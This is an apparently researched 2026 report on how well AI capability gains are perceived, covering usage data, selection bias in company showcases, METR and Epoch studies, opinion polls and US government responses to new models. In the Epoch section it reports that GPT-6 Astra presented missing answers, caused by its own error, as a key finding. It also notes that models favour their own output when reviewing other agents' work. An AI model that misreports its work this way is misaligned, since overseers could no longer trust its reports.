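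Differences in need can explain a sevenfold gap between people on the same price plan. A person who wants recipes and a person who wants help with statistics may both be getting everything they need. Reasoning tokens measure how much work the model did, but they are a poor guide to whether the answer was good or whether more work would have improved it. Heavy users of almost any product use it several times as much as typical users, so a large gap in use doesn't by itself show an overhang.

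The comparison with OpenAI's staff is also flawed because it sets an average against a median. A few employees with very heavy use can raise the average well above a typical employee's use.

OpenAI says its measure is an imperfect proxy, but argues that the true overhang is probably larger because the comparison leaves out the most advanced customers and tools. The results also depend on who chooses to subscribe. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. As OpenAI notes, $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there may be unusually keen users.

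OpenAI also has a commercial interest in persuading people that they use AI too little. The report promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI says that AI's usefulness will "scale directly with compute power", which the company sells. That essay also defines the overhang differently, as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. The January report offers little evidence about value. It cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose jobs suit AI would probably do both.

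Differences between companies have also grown. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top tenth of its business customers generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June, though both groups had access to the same models. A large gap is unsurprising because OpenAI picks the top firms each month by tokens per user. The increase is more informative, and probably reflects some firms moving to agents, which write far more text than chatbots, while others kept using chat.

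### What happened inside OpenAI

OpenAI is an example of what can happen without most of the barriers. Its staff have no limits on their use of AI, know the latest models well, and can ask colleagues for help. Engineers were the first to switch to Codex, and according to OpenAI, its average engineer had moved most of their AI use there by December 2025.

The lawyers' and recruiters' work is closer to that of other office workers. In January 2026 they hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20 per cent of their AI output, and about a month later, roughly 75 per cent. OpenAI had improved the product and run training sessions in the meantime, but its lawyers' work is unlikely to have changed much in a single month. So their earlier reliance on chat probably had more to do with habit, training and the product than with a lack of suitable work.

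Legal staff at OpenAI's business customers are still at an earlier stage in adopting Codex. It produced an average of 1.9 per cent of each person's AI output, but 17.6 per cent of the group's total output because a few people used it heavily.

People at OpenAI also have reasons to use Codex that other office workers don't, since their employer makes it and was encouraging them to adopt it. Everyone who wrote the study worked for OpenAI as an employee or paid contractor. The study's figures measure how much text the agents produced, so they can't show whether the lawyers did better legal work.

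Even at OpenAI, the typical employee's experience of agents is quite different from that of the heaviest users. On 11 June 2026, the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours in total. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which takes about three agents working around the clock.

### Gains that non-programmers can see

Programmers are probably not the only people who can see these gains. Anthropic's study of Claude Code suggests that people in other jobs do nearly as well with coding agents. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person achieved their aim and there was solid evidence for it, such as code that passed its tests or explicit confirmation from the user. Among sessions that produced code, the rate of verified success was 34 per cent for people in software jobs and 29 per cent for people in other jobs. When Anthropic included partial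 successes, the rates were 89 and 88 per cent.

Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, so an accountant who had never written code but knew exactly which rules a script had to follow could count as an expert. Novices' sessions were verified successes 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users. Someone who tries an agent on a subject they don't know may therefore come away with a low opinion of it, even though it might have impressed them on a problem from their own job.

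The people in this study had chosen to use Claude Code, and those who would have struggled most may never have started. Claude judged success from transcripts, which did not show whether anyone used the code afterwards. The study is still good evidence that many people without a programming background could see at least some of the gains if they tried a suitable task.

People can recognise some improvements without expertise, because they can judge how a website or a 3D object looks without reading its code. The developer who at first saw no difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also found Gemini 3 hard to tell from other models overall, but thought it designed much better-looking websites. Willison writes that over about four months in 2026, leading models became very good at 3D modelling and could produce a credible 3D version of almost anything he asked for.

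Games are an even clearer case, because making one can take an agent many hours, while a player can tell within minutes whether it is good. In August, Willison had Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist. It looked like a game but played very badly, and a version by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra became dull after about 90 seconds. In the autumn, he gave Opus 5.5 a strategy game of his and told it to make the game much more fun. It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. Anyone could enjoy such a game without realising that an AI had made it, or that no model could have made it so well a few months earlier.

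## Could heavy users and AI companies be overrating the gains?

People who run agents every day see things that casual users miss, but they aren't necessarily reliable judges of how much AI helps. Many of them build or sell AI products. They hear about other people's results mainly when those results are good, and they rarely do the same job with and without AI to compare. When researchers made that comparison, they found that the users' impressions were badly wrong.

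### How AI companies choose their showcases

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) is a series of customer stories. In one, Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to leave running overnight. Another is about Cursor, which Anthropic calls "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model as well as its own. Cursor sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in saying that they work, even though it may well be neutral between Anthropic and OpenAI.

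Such stories can be true and still mislead. Suppose 50 customers each try an overnight job that works one time in 20. On average two or three will succeed, and there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will. The company can then publish an honest account of each success, and readers who never hear about the other customers will assume that such jobs usually work. To estimate the success rate, they would need to know how many people tried, which these stories seldom include. Companies do sometimes report failures. Anthropic, for example, described the failed attempts that came before its first Fermat proof, and admitted that all its agents' fantasy games were bad.

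The tasks in showcases are also unusual. Proofs, rebuilt programs and security holes make good demonstrations because a computer can check them, which is also partly why models have improved most on such work. Success on these tasks is weak evidence of how well models do work that is harder to check, such as writing a marketing plan.

O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showing that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the firm's index but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It also took more than four minutes to produce its first token. At the model's list price, $26.54 would pay for the output of about 1,300 short chat replies. O'Shei concludes that this way of working suits overnight jobs, such as searching for proofs or reading legal documents, but is a poor fit for anything a person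 is waiting for.

Outsiders can't always check what a company says about its model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 when it came out in June, because its safeguards kept passing their requests to a weaker model. On one test, ProgramBench, this happened every time. So the testers couldn't confirm Anthropic's results, but their own scores may have been too low.

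### Developers' estimates of their own speed

The best-known evidence that users misjudge AI comes from an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

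The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025, but people may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the idea that AI slows developers down.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February. The experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

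| Developers | Start of experiment | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Members of the original group who returned | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. METR still thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than these figures suggest, because the people and tasks that benefit most were missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the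 pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

An experiment can miss most of the gain from AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves a developer 60 per cent of the time on a third of their tasks and 5 per cent on the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is 23 per cent. If the developer submits only the tasks with the smaller saving, the experiment will find a saving of 5 per cent.

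METR also had trouble measuring how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once, because they often did something else while the agents worked. Timing one person on one task is a poor way to study this kind of work, so the follow-up can neither confirm nor refute what the heaviest users of agents believe about their own speed.

METR (2026) then asked more careful questions in a survey of 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers, run between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because a researcher might, for example, use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed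 one.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's employees, who know about the 2025 experiment, gave lower answers than any other group. The median respondent also thought AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the experiment involved different people and different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt the respondents' memories.

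The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, too. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch AI avoided relying on self-reports by giving models its staff's work and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. In an October 2026 round, it tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

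Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean they did 65 per cent of the job. For instance, they could suggest promising research questions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments.

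In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only its report could easily have missed the mistake and might have found this convincing.

Hong repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for teams of agents because they often rely on one model to review another's work.

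The November results also show that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to performance on a particular job. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's general index, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. An index that averages many tests can hide such large differences. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier Astra model led the index overall but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming.

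Testing models on different jobs can reverse their ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. They published their results nine days after Epoch's and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they called it bad at software engineering.

Epoch's result has its own selection effect, because dropping tasks that models can do makes them look worse. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

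The test also provides some of the better evidence for rapid progress. People judged the work by hand and found that Fable 5.1 met 65 per cent of the criteria in October and Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent in November. If the two rounds are comparable, the share of unmet criteria fell by about half.

### Other tests of realistic work

Results on other tests are similar. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents attempted real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges compared the results with a paid professional's work. Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the test first came out. The Center also gave the newer models a better harness, so the models themselves may not account for all of the gain.

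The lowest score comes from AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis that simulates office projects lasting several weeks. The agent has to find what it needs in thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on 3 per cent of tasks.

Such a score can make a model's work sound worse than it is. A model that meets each of 20 independent criteria 84 per cent of the time will meet all 20 only about 3 per cent of the time, even though most of its work is right. But this doesn't fully explain the results on AA-Briefcase, where no model met even half the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. The Decoder adds that weaker models made obvious mistakes, such as overlooking relevant files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that depended on combining several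 sources. A busy manager could easily accept work that lacked those details.

Agents are less successful at programming, supposedly their strongest skill, when they work in a company's private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks from code licensed from businesses, involving matters such as billing and tax. The best combination, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8 per cent. The agents had to work out each company's own rules and habits, which is closer to what most programmers do than the work in *MirrorCode*, where the original program defines exactly what the agent must produce. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, though.

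Most of these tests are also new, and a test attracts more attention if the best models fail it. The people who publicize AI's most striking failures therefore have a test to promote, just as the companies that publicize its most striking successes have a product to sell.

### Experts on the same model

Experienced users disagree even about the same model. After several weeks with Fable 5.2, Willison had no doubt that it was useful, but he was still unsure whether it was a turning point or another incremental improvement. In three weeks he had published eight new versions of two of his programs, fixing problems he had been thinking about or putting off for years. But some of those jobs may have become worth doing only because the model made them easy, and the number of releases doesn't measure how valuable the work was.

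In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thought that for most purposes it was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model. Kan and colleagues thought Fable 5.2 was smart but too expensive for many tasks.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more enthusiastic. He called Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, counting only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. In one test, he asked it for the most impressive thing he could share with readers at its launch, and it made a video with a twist ending on the first attempt, without any feedback. But the model could choose what to make, which an employee rarely can. Mollick also found that it fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Its weaknesses were harder to describe than those of older models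 because they were no longer simple errors.

These opinions conflict less than they seem to. Mowshowitz compared Fable 5.2 with the next-best model on everyday tasks, Kan and colleagues considered its price, and Mollick explored the limits of what it could do, so each would answer differently if asked only whether it is "a big step forward".

Experts can also underrate a model. In September 2026, Willison reassured an audience that people still had a role because AI couldn't design a fun game. Within a month, Opus 5.5 had changed his mind. In *My Honest Review of Claude Fable 5*, Vo (2026) praised Fable 5 for long analyses and exhaustive technical investigations, but found it much weaker at tasks many people would try first, such as designing a web page from a single request or writing a readable product plan. A reviewer who tried only those tasks would have missed its main strengths.

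### Proofs and attacks

Some results don't depend on anyone's impression. A computer-checked proof is no less correct if the company that announced it was boasting or didn't mention its failed attempts, though those failures matter to someone who wants to know what the next proof will cost. The same largely applies to a rebuilt program that passes thousands of tests the agent never saw.

Doubts about reliability also matter less when the worry is misuse. Suppose an agent breaks into a computer system on 5 per cent of attempts, and each attempt costs $500. A criminal would pay $10,000 on average for each success, so the attacks are profitable if the data inside is worth more than that. A successful break-in is also usually easy to recognise. This assumes failed attempts don't alert the defenders, though some probably would.

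OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much retrying can help. One test had models work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 88 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9 to 68.7 per cent. The three extra attempts removed over nine tenths of Astra's failures but less than a third of Sol's, presumably because many of the tasks were too hard for Sol. In a separate test, Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, but it is reporting both flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check whether they are real.

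Neither reply supports the claim that agents can do most office work. Employers need work that is good enough nearly every time, at a reasonable price, and they usually have no automatic way to check it.

### Which gains hold up

The best-supported gains are on long tasks whose results can be checked reliably, especially in mathematics and programming. The finished proofs and programs exist, though critics can fairly object that such tasks are unusual and expensive, or that people supplied part of the plan.

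Agents also seem to be improving at less tidy work, though from a low level. Human judges saw improvement in the freelance projects and in Epoch's own tasks, and neither result relies on users' self-assessments. The evidence does not support the claim that agents can already replace the people who do such work. METR's judgment tasks support the same conclusion.

Claims about productivity are harder to assess. AI probably saves many developers time by now, but nobody has measured how much time it saves the heaviest users of agents, and their own estimates of twofold or tenfold gains are weak evidence. Accounts of agents working unattended all night show that this sometimes succeeds, but we can't tell how often without knowing the number of failures.

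The evidence is thinnest for large teams of agents. Epoch tested models one at a time, and METR could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Outside mathematics, programming and finding security holes, hardly anyone has tested whether a hundred agents do better work than one.

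## What have the public and governments concluded about AI progress?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, even though they miss most of its recent gains. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults said so in a poll in late September 2026. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 per cent thought it too slow. In a poll released that month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

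These results count against Lovely's prediction in January 2025 that the public would ignore progress it couldn't see. But they don't show that people know what AI can do, because someone can be alarmed about AI without having heard of AI agents.

### Speed, ability and danger

People who say that AI is developing "too fast" are comparing its pace with the pace they would like, so they could give that answer even if they thought AI was improving slowly. The share who say it has stayed fairly steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 per cent in February 2026. It was 71 per cent in an early May poll by YouGov (2026) and 64 per cent in September. Meanwhile, the best time horizons were several times longer by November than at the start of the year. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and 16 per cent of Pew's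 respondents chose "not sure", an option Pew offered, but there is no sign that opinion followed the technology.

A Quinnipiac University poll in March measured beliefs about the speed of AI progress more directly. Fifty-one per cent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 per cent said about as fast, and 8 per cent said more slowly. These answers also depend on what people had expected, but they are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that progress has stalled.

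Most people are sceptical about what AI can do now. In the same poll, 76 per cent thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025, in which 70 per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. They were right, but we can infer little from their answers about what they know of agents. A person can know that chatbots invent facts without knowing that an agent can rebuild a large program overnight.

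Pollsters have trouble asking the public about AI progress. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion about AI at Pew, said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Pew asks about broad attitudes and avoids anything very technical. Even then, around a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions. None of these polls asked how long a job an AI system can do by itself, so we can't use them to measure how far the public underrates agents.

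Answers about danger depend heavily on the wording.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | They were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | They were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | It was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |

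Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with, because someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a hundred can reasonably be concerned about it. YouGov's question covers technologies other than AI, but agreeing with it means believing that one *will* end the human race. The last figure comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters that asked whether they expect extinction. Jain (2026) points out in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6 per cent of these voters ranked AI among their top two issues, and that a quarter thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. So only about one in 14 of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, hardly more than among other voters. Those who expected extinction but didn't make AI a priority may not have meant their answer very seriously, or may have thought that politicians could do nothing about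 it.

When Quinnipiac University asked people which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reported that most Americans worried that models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

General attitudes to AI are easier to establish. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and excluded surveys that anyone could sign up for. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. That ratio of more than five to one is up from about two to one in 2021, although Pew introduced the question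 differently then.

### Do people who know AI better judge it differently?

If first-hand experience shapes people's judgment of AI, those who know it well should answer differently from those who don't. In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how much they felt they knew about AI, which allows a rough comparison. The table adds together some of the published answers.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited | Not excited at all | Trust AI information most or almost all of the time |
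|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 44% | 36% | 25% |
| A good amount | 39% | 44% | 24% | 26% |
| Just some | 35% | 37% | 28% | 19% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 12% | 54% | 12% |

People who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned about it. They were also much more likely to be excited than people who said they knew hardly anything, so knowledge seems to go with stronger feelings in both directions. Age doesn't explain the concern, because adults born after 1996 were the most likely to claim a great deal of knowledge but slightly less likely than average to be very concerned.

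However, only about 200 people put themselves in the top group, and some will have overrated themselves. Politics made as much difference as knowledge, with 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans very concerned. The table also doesn't show whether learning about AI worries people or worried people read more about it.

Using AI more doesn't seem to make people optimistic about it. *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly*, AInauten's summary of Pew's February results, reports that 66 per cent of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 49 per cent of all adults. Yet 48 per cent of adults under 30 expect AI to have negative effects on society. Gallup found a similar pattern across countries, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries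 with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. But rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including the kinds of jobs that AI might replace.

Surveys of AI use are also unreliable because people don't know how much they use it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted how they would do a set of small tasks. Almost none expected to use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54 per cent did. If people misjudge even this, a survey can't reliably separate light users from heavy ones, let alone identify those who have watched an agent work for hours.

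*When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) describes a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, in which the experts were more optimistic in nearly every area, at least about the benefits. According to AI Directory, 84 per cent of the experts and 44 per cent of the public thought AI would help medical care over the next 20 years. On how people do their jobs, the figures were 73 and 23 per cent. The experts presumably expected larger gains in AI capability than the public did, and this made them more positive rather than more fearful. However, many of them work in the field and so have reasons to think well of it, and the survey predates most of the gains on long tasks.

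Experts' views on extinction are harder to compare with the public's because researchers have usually asked experts for a probability. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A researcher who answers 5 per cent could easily be "very concerned", so these results may not conflict with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people arriving at a talk at Harvard, and their median answer was about 50 per cent. These people chose to attend an event about this risk, so they don't represent the public or people who know AI well.

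The evidence gives little support to the idea that people are calm about AI because they haven't seen what it can do, but it can't rule out that seeing more would change their minds. Researchers could test this by giving half of a randomly chosen group a month with a good coding agent and then asking everyone about AI's speed, abilities and dangers, which none of these studies did.

### How Washington interpreted GPT-5

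Officials' judgments matter more than the average voter's because officials can act on theirs. In August 2025, some officials drew conclusions about AI progress from a product launch.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that even free users would get the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence. Five days later, Axios' *AI+* (2025) reported that the model had "landed with a thud" despite strong benchmark scores. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* notes that early testers were enthusiastic, but observers soon found the model not much better than others on the market.

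Some of the disappointment had little to do with GPT-5's abilities. It was a system that passed each request to one of several models, and the part that chose between them didn't work properly at first. Users also disliked the tight limits and the new personality. According to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, the new number also led people to expect a much bigger model, but GPT-5 was a refinement. OpenAI had already released much of the progress since GPT-4 under other names, such as o3.

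Two days after the launch, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post. Sacks argued that if AI were about to improve itself rapidly, one model would be pulling away from the rest, but the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He also said that predictions of mass job loss were as overhyped as artificial general intelligence itself.

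Sacks saw strong improvement in quality and price, and warned that the situation could change. His main point, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also emphasised, was that power was spread among several companies. This may well have been true, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI was improving, because five companies can all advance quickly at once.

He also wrote that models needed heavy prompting, and that people had to check the output and repeat the process many times to get anything of business value. That was a fair description of much AI use in August, but it quickly became outdated. Willison recalls that Claude Code's default result was generally right for the first time with Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November.

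Others in Washington went further. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz complained that people there were rapidly deciding that GPT-5 was a failure and that artificial general intelligence was no longer a worry. He quotes Dave Kasten, known to acquaintances as their "AI policy friend", who said many people who barely used AI had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. This is an anecdote, but these people were doing what Lovely had feared. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, later wrote that the idea that artificial general intelligence was imminent had been "effectively proven wrong".

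Measurements on long tasks gave a different impression. GPT-5's time horizon was more than twice that of the best model in March, which implies a doubling time of roughly four months. Transformer observed that GPT-5 fitted the existing exponential trend perfectly. But sceptics also had some evidence. In the same week, METR reported that agents often wrote working code that a project couldn't use without further effort, so automatic scoring might exaggerate how useful the agents were.

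METR's next estimate, in November, was a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Taken alone, this would suggest slow growth, with a doubling time of about a year. But the range of uncertainty ran from 75 to 350 minutes, and METR considered the result on trend. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 then reached four hours and 50 minutes. Someone who followed only OpenAI's models could have kept believing in a slowdown for most of the autumn, even if they read METR's reports.

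It is less clear whether GPT-5's reception changed any policy. Mowshowitz feared that a false impression would lead to bad decisions, but argued that the administration had already settled on its course. Before GPT-5 came out, it had treated the "AI race" as a contest for market share and made a deal with the United Arab Emirates. In his view, the launch only gave it a new talking point. Sacks's later statements fit this view. In January 2026, after coding agents had plainly improved, he was still warning that pessimism about AI could lose America the race (Fortune, 2026).

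Inexperience also poorly explains what Sacks and Krishnan said. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that Krishnan had worked at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter and had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Men with such backgrounds could have asked people at any AI company what its best models could do. Their views probably owed more to their general attitude to regulation, and perhaps to the interests of the industry they came from. Lack of first-hand experience more plausibly explains the views of Kasten's acquaintances.

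The episode also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's recommendation to release better models step by step. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that this approach gives people and institutions time to adjust. It works only if they can see each step, and they often can't when the gains are on long tasks.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was restricting Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Within a month, the White House was planning new oversight. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that a possible executive order would set up a working group of officials and technology executives to consider options including a formal government review of new models. Some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models but have no power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was drafting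 a plan for the Pentagon to test models before any level of government used them. A White House official called talk of possible orders speculation.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos. Governments normally use such controls to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, but Willison writes that these controls "effectively banned the model" for American customers too. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

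Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

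The public had no access to Mythos, so officials can't have reached these conclusions through everyday use. They had Anthropic's announcement and whatever companies and security agencies told them in private. A government can therefore react strongly to a gain that almost nobody has experienced if a source it trusts reports it.

### Do institutions ignore steady progress and then lurch?

In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Mollick writes that when an ability doubles at regular intervals, each gain is larger than the last, but people experience the growth as a series of shocks. For example, AI isn't a real threat to computer security "until suddenly it is", and then governments improvise. He thinks this pattern explains the turbulence around AI better than hype does, and he doesn't expect the turbulence to settle soon because institutions make decisions slowly, by committee.

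At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, an organisation that reviews its AI policy once a year will find a time horizon about ten times longer at each review. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would be about three times longer. Even if the organisation read every graph correctly on the day of its review, it could still be badly out of date for most of the year.

When AI capability grows steadily, its dangers emerge gradually. Suppose a hacking job would take a skilled person eight times as long as an agent's current time horizon. On METR's curve, with β equal to 1, the agent succeeds on 11 per cent of attempts. If its horizon doubles every four months, its success rate rises to 20 per cent after four months, 33 per cent after eight and 50 per cent after a year. An agency that ran such tests every few months would see the threat coming, while one that didn't might think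 it had appeared suddenly. Even an 11 per cent success rate should worry an agency, since a criminal can retry until an attack works.

There was probably also a real jump in this case. Epoch AI later judged that Mythos's ability to exploit security flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, so even an attentive government would have been somewhat surprised.

The US government's record from January to July 2026 fits Mollick's account fairly well. The administration's top AI adviser warned against pessimism in January, officials were discussing formal reviews in May, and in June the government used a law designed for other purposes, then reversed the result after 19 days.

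Other institutions fit less well with Mollick's view that institutions fail to follow the steady growth in AI's abilities. Under President Biden, the US government concentrated on safety and regulation, and many officials already believed that rapid growth in those abilities could become dangerous by the end of the decade. That approach changed because of an election, not because the technology surprised anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before release and publishes its own estimates of how much programming work an AI system can do from a single prompt, so at least one government has been measuring the growth. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5’s botched launch*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommends this kind of testing to break a cycle in which every disappointing release gives sceptics new material.

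Americans' opinion of AI worsened most in the year when parts of Washington decided that progress was slowing, and hardly changed in the months when the government reversed that view. In April 2025, 44 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share rose to 55 per cent by March 2026 and was 53 per cent in September, after the Mythos announcement, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the break-in at Hugging Face.

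This also makes public pressure an unlikely cause of the government's change. According to Quinnipiac University, 74 per cent of Americans thought in March 2026 that the government was doing too little to regulate AI, but 69 per cent had thought so a year earlier, when the government did not intervene. The intervention did not win public approval either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in September.

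Most of the lobbying was against intervention, so it can't explain why the administration intervened. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to support AI-friendly candidates and light regulation. Lobbying may help explain why the administration had no suitable rules when it decided to act, and so had to improvise.

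Politics may have affected how the US government acted. The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude, which could have made officials more willing to coerce the company. But they restricted OpenAI's next model too, so hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the restrictions. Competition with China could have been a reason for or against them. According to Ortutay and Sanders, Trump opposes slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, but the same fear is also a reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from reaching China.

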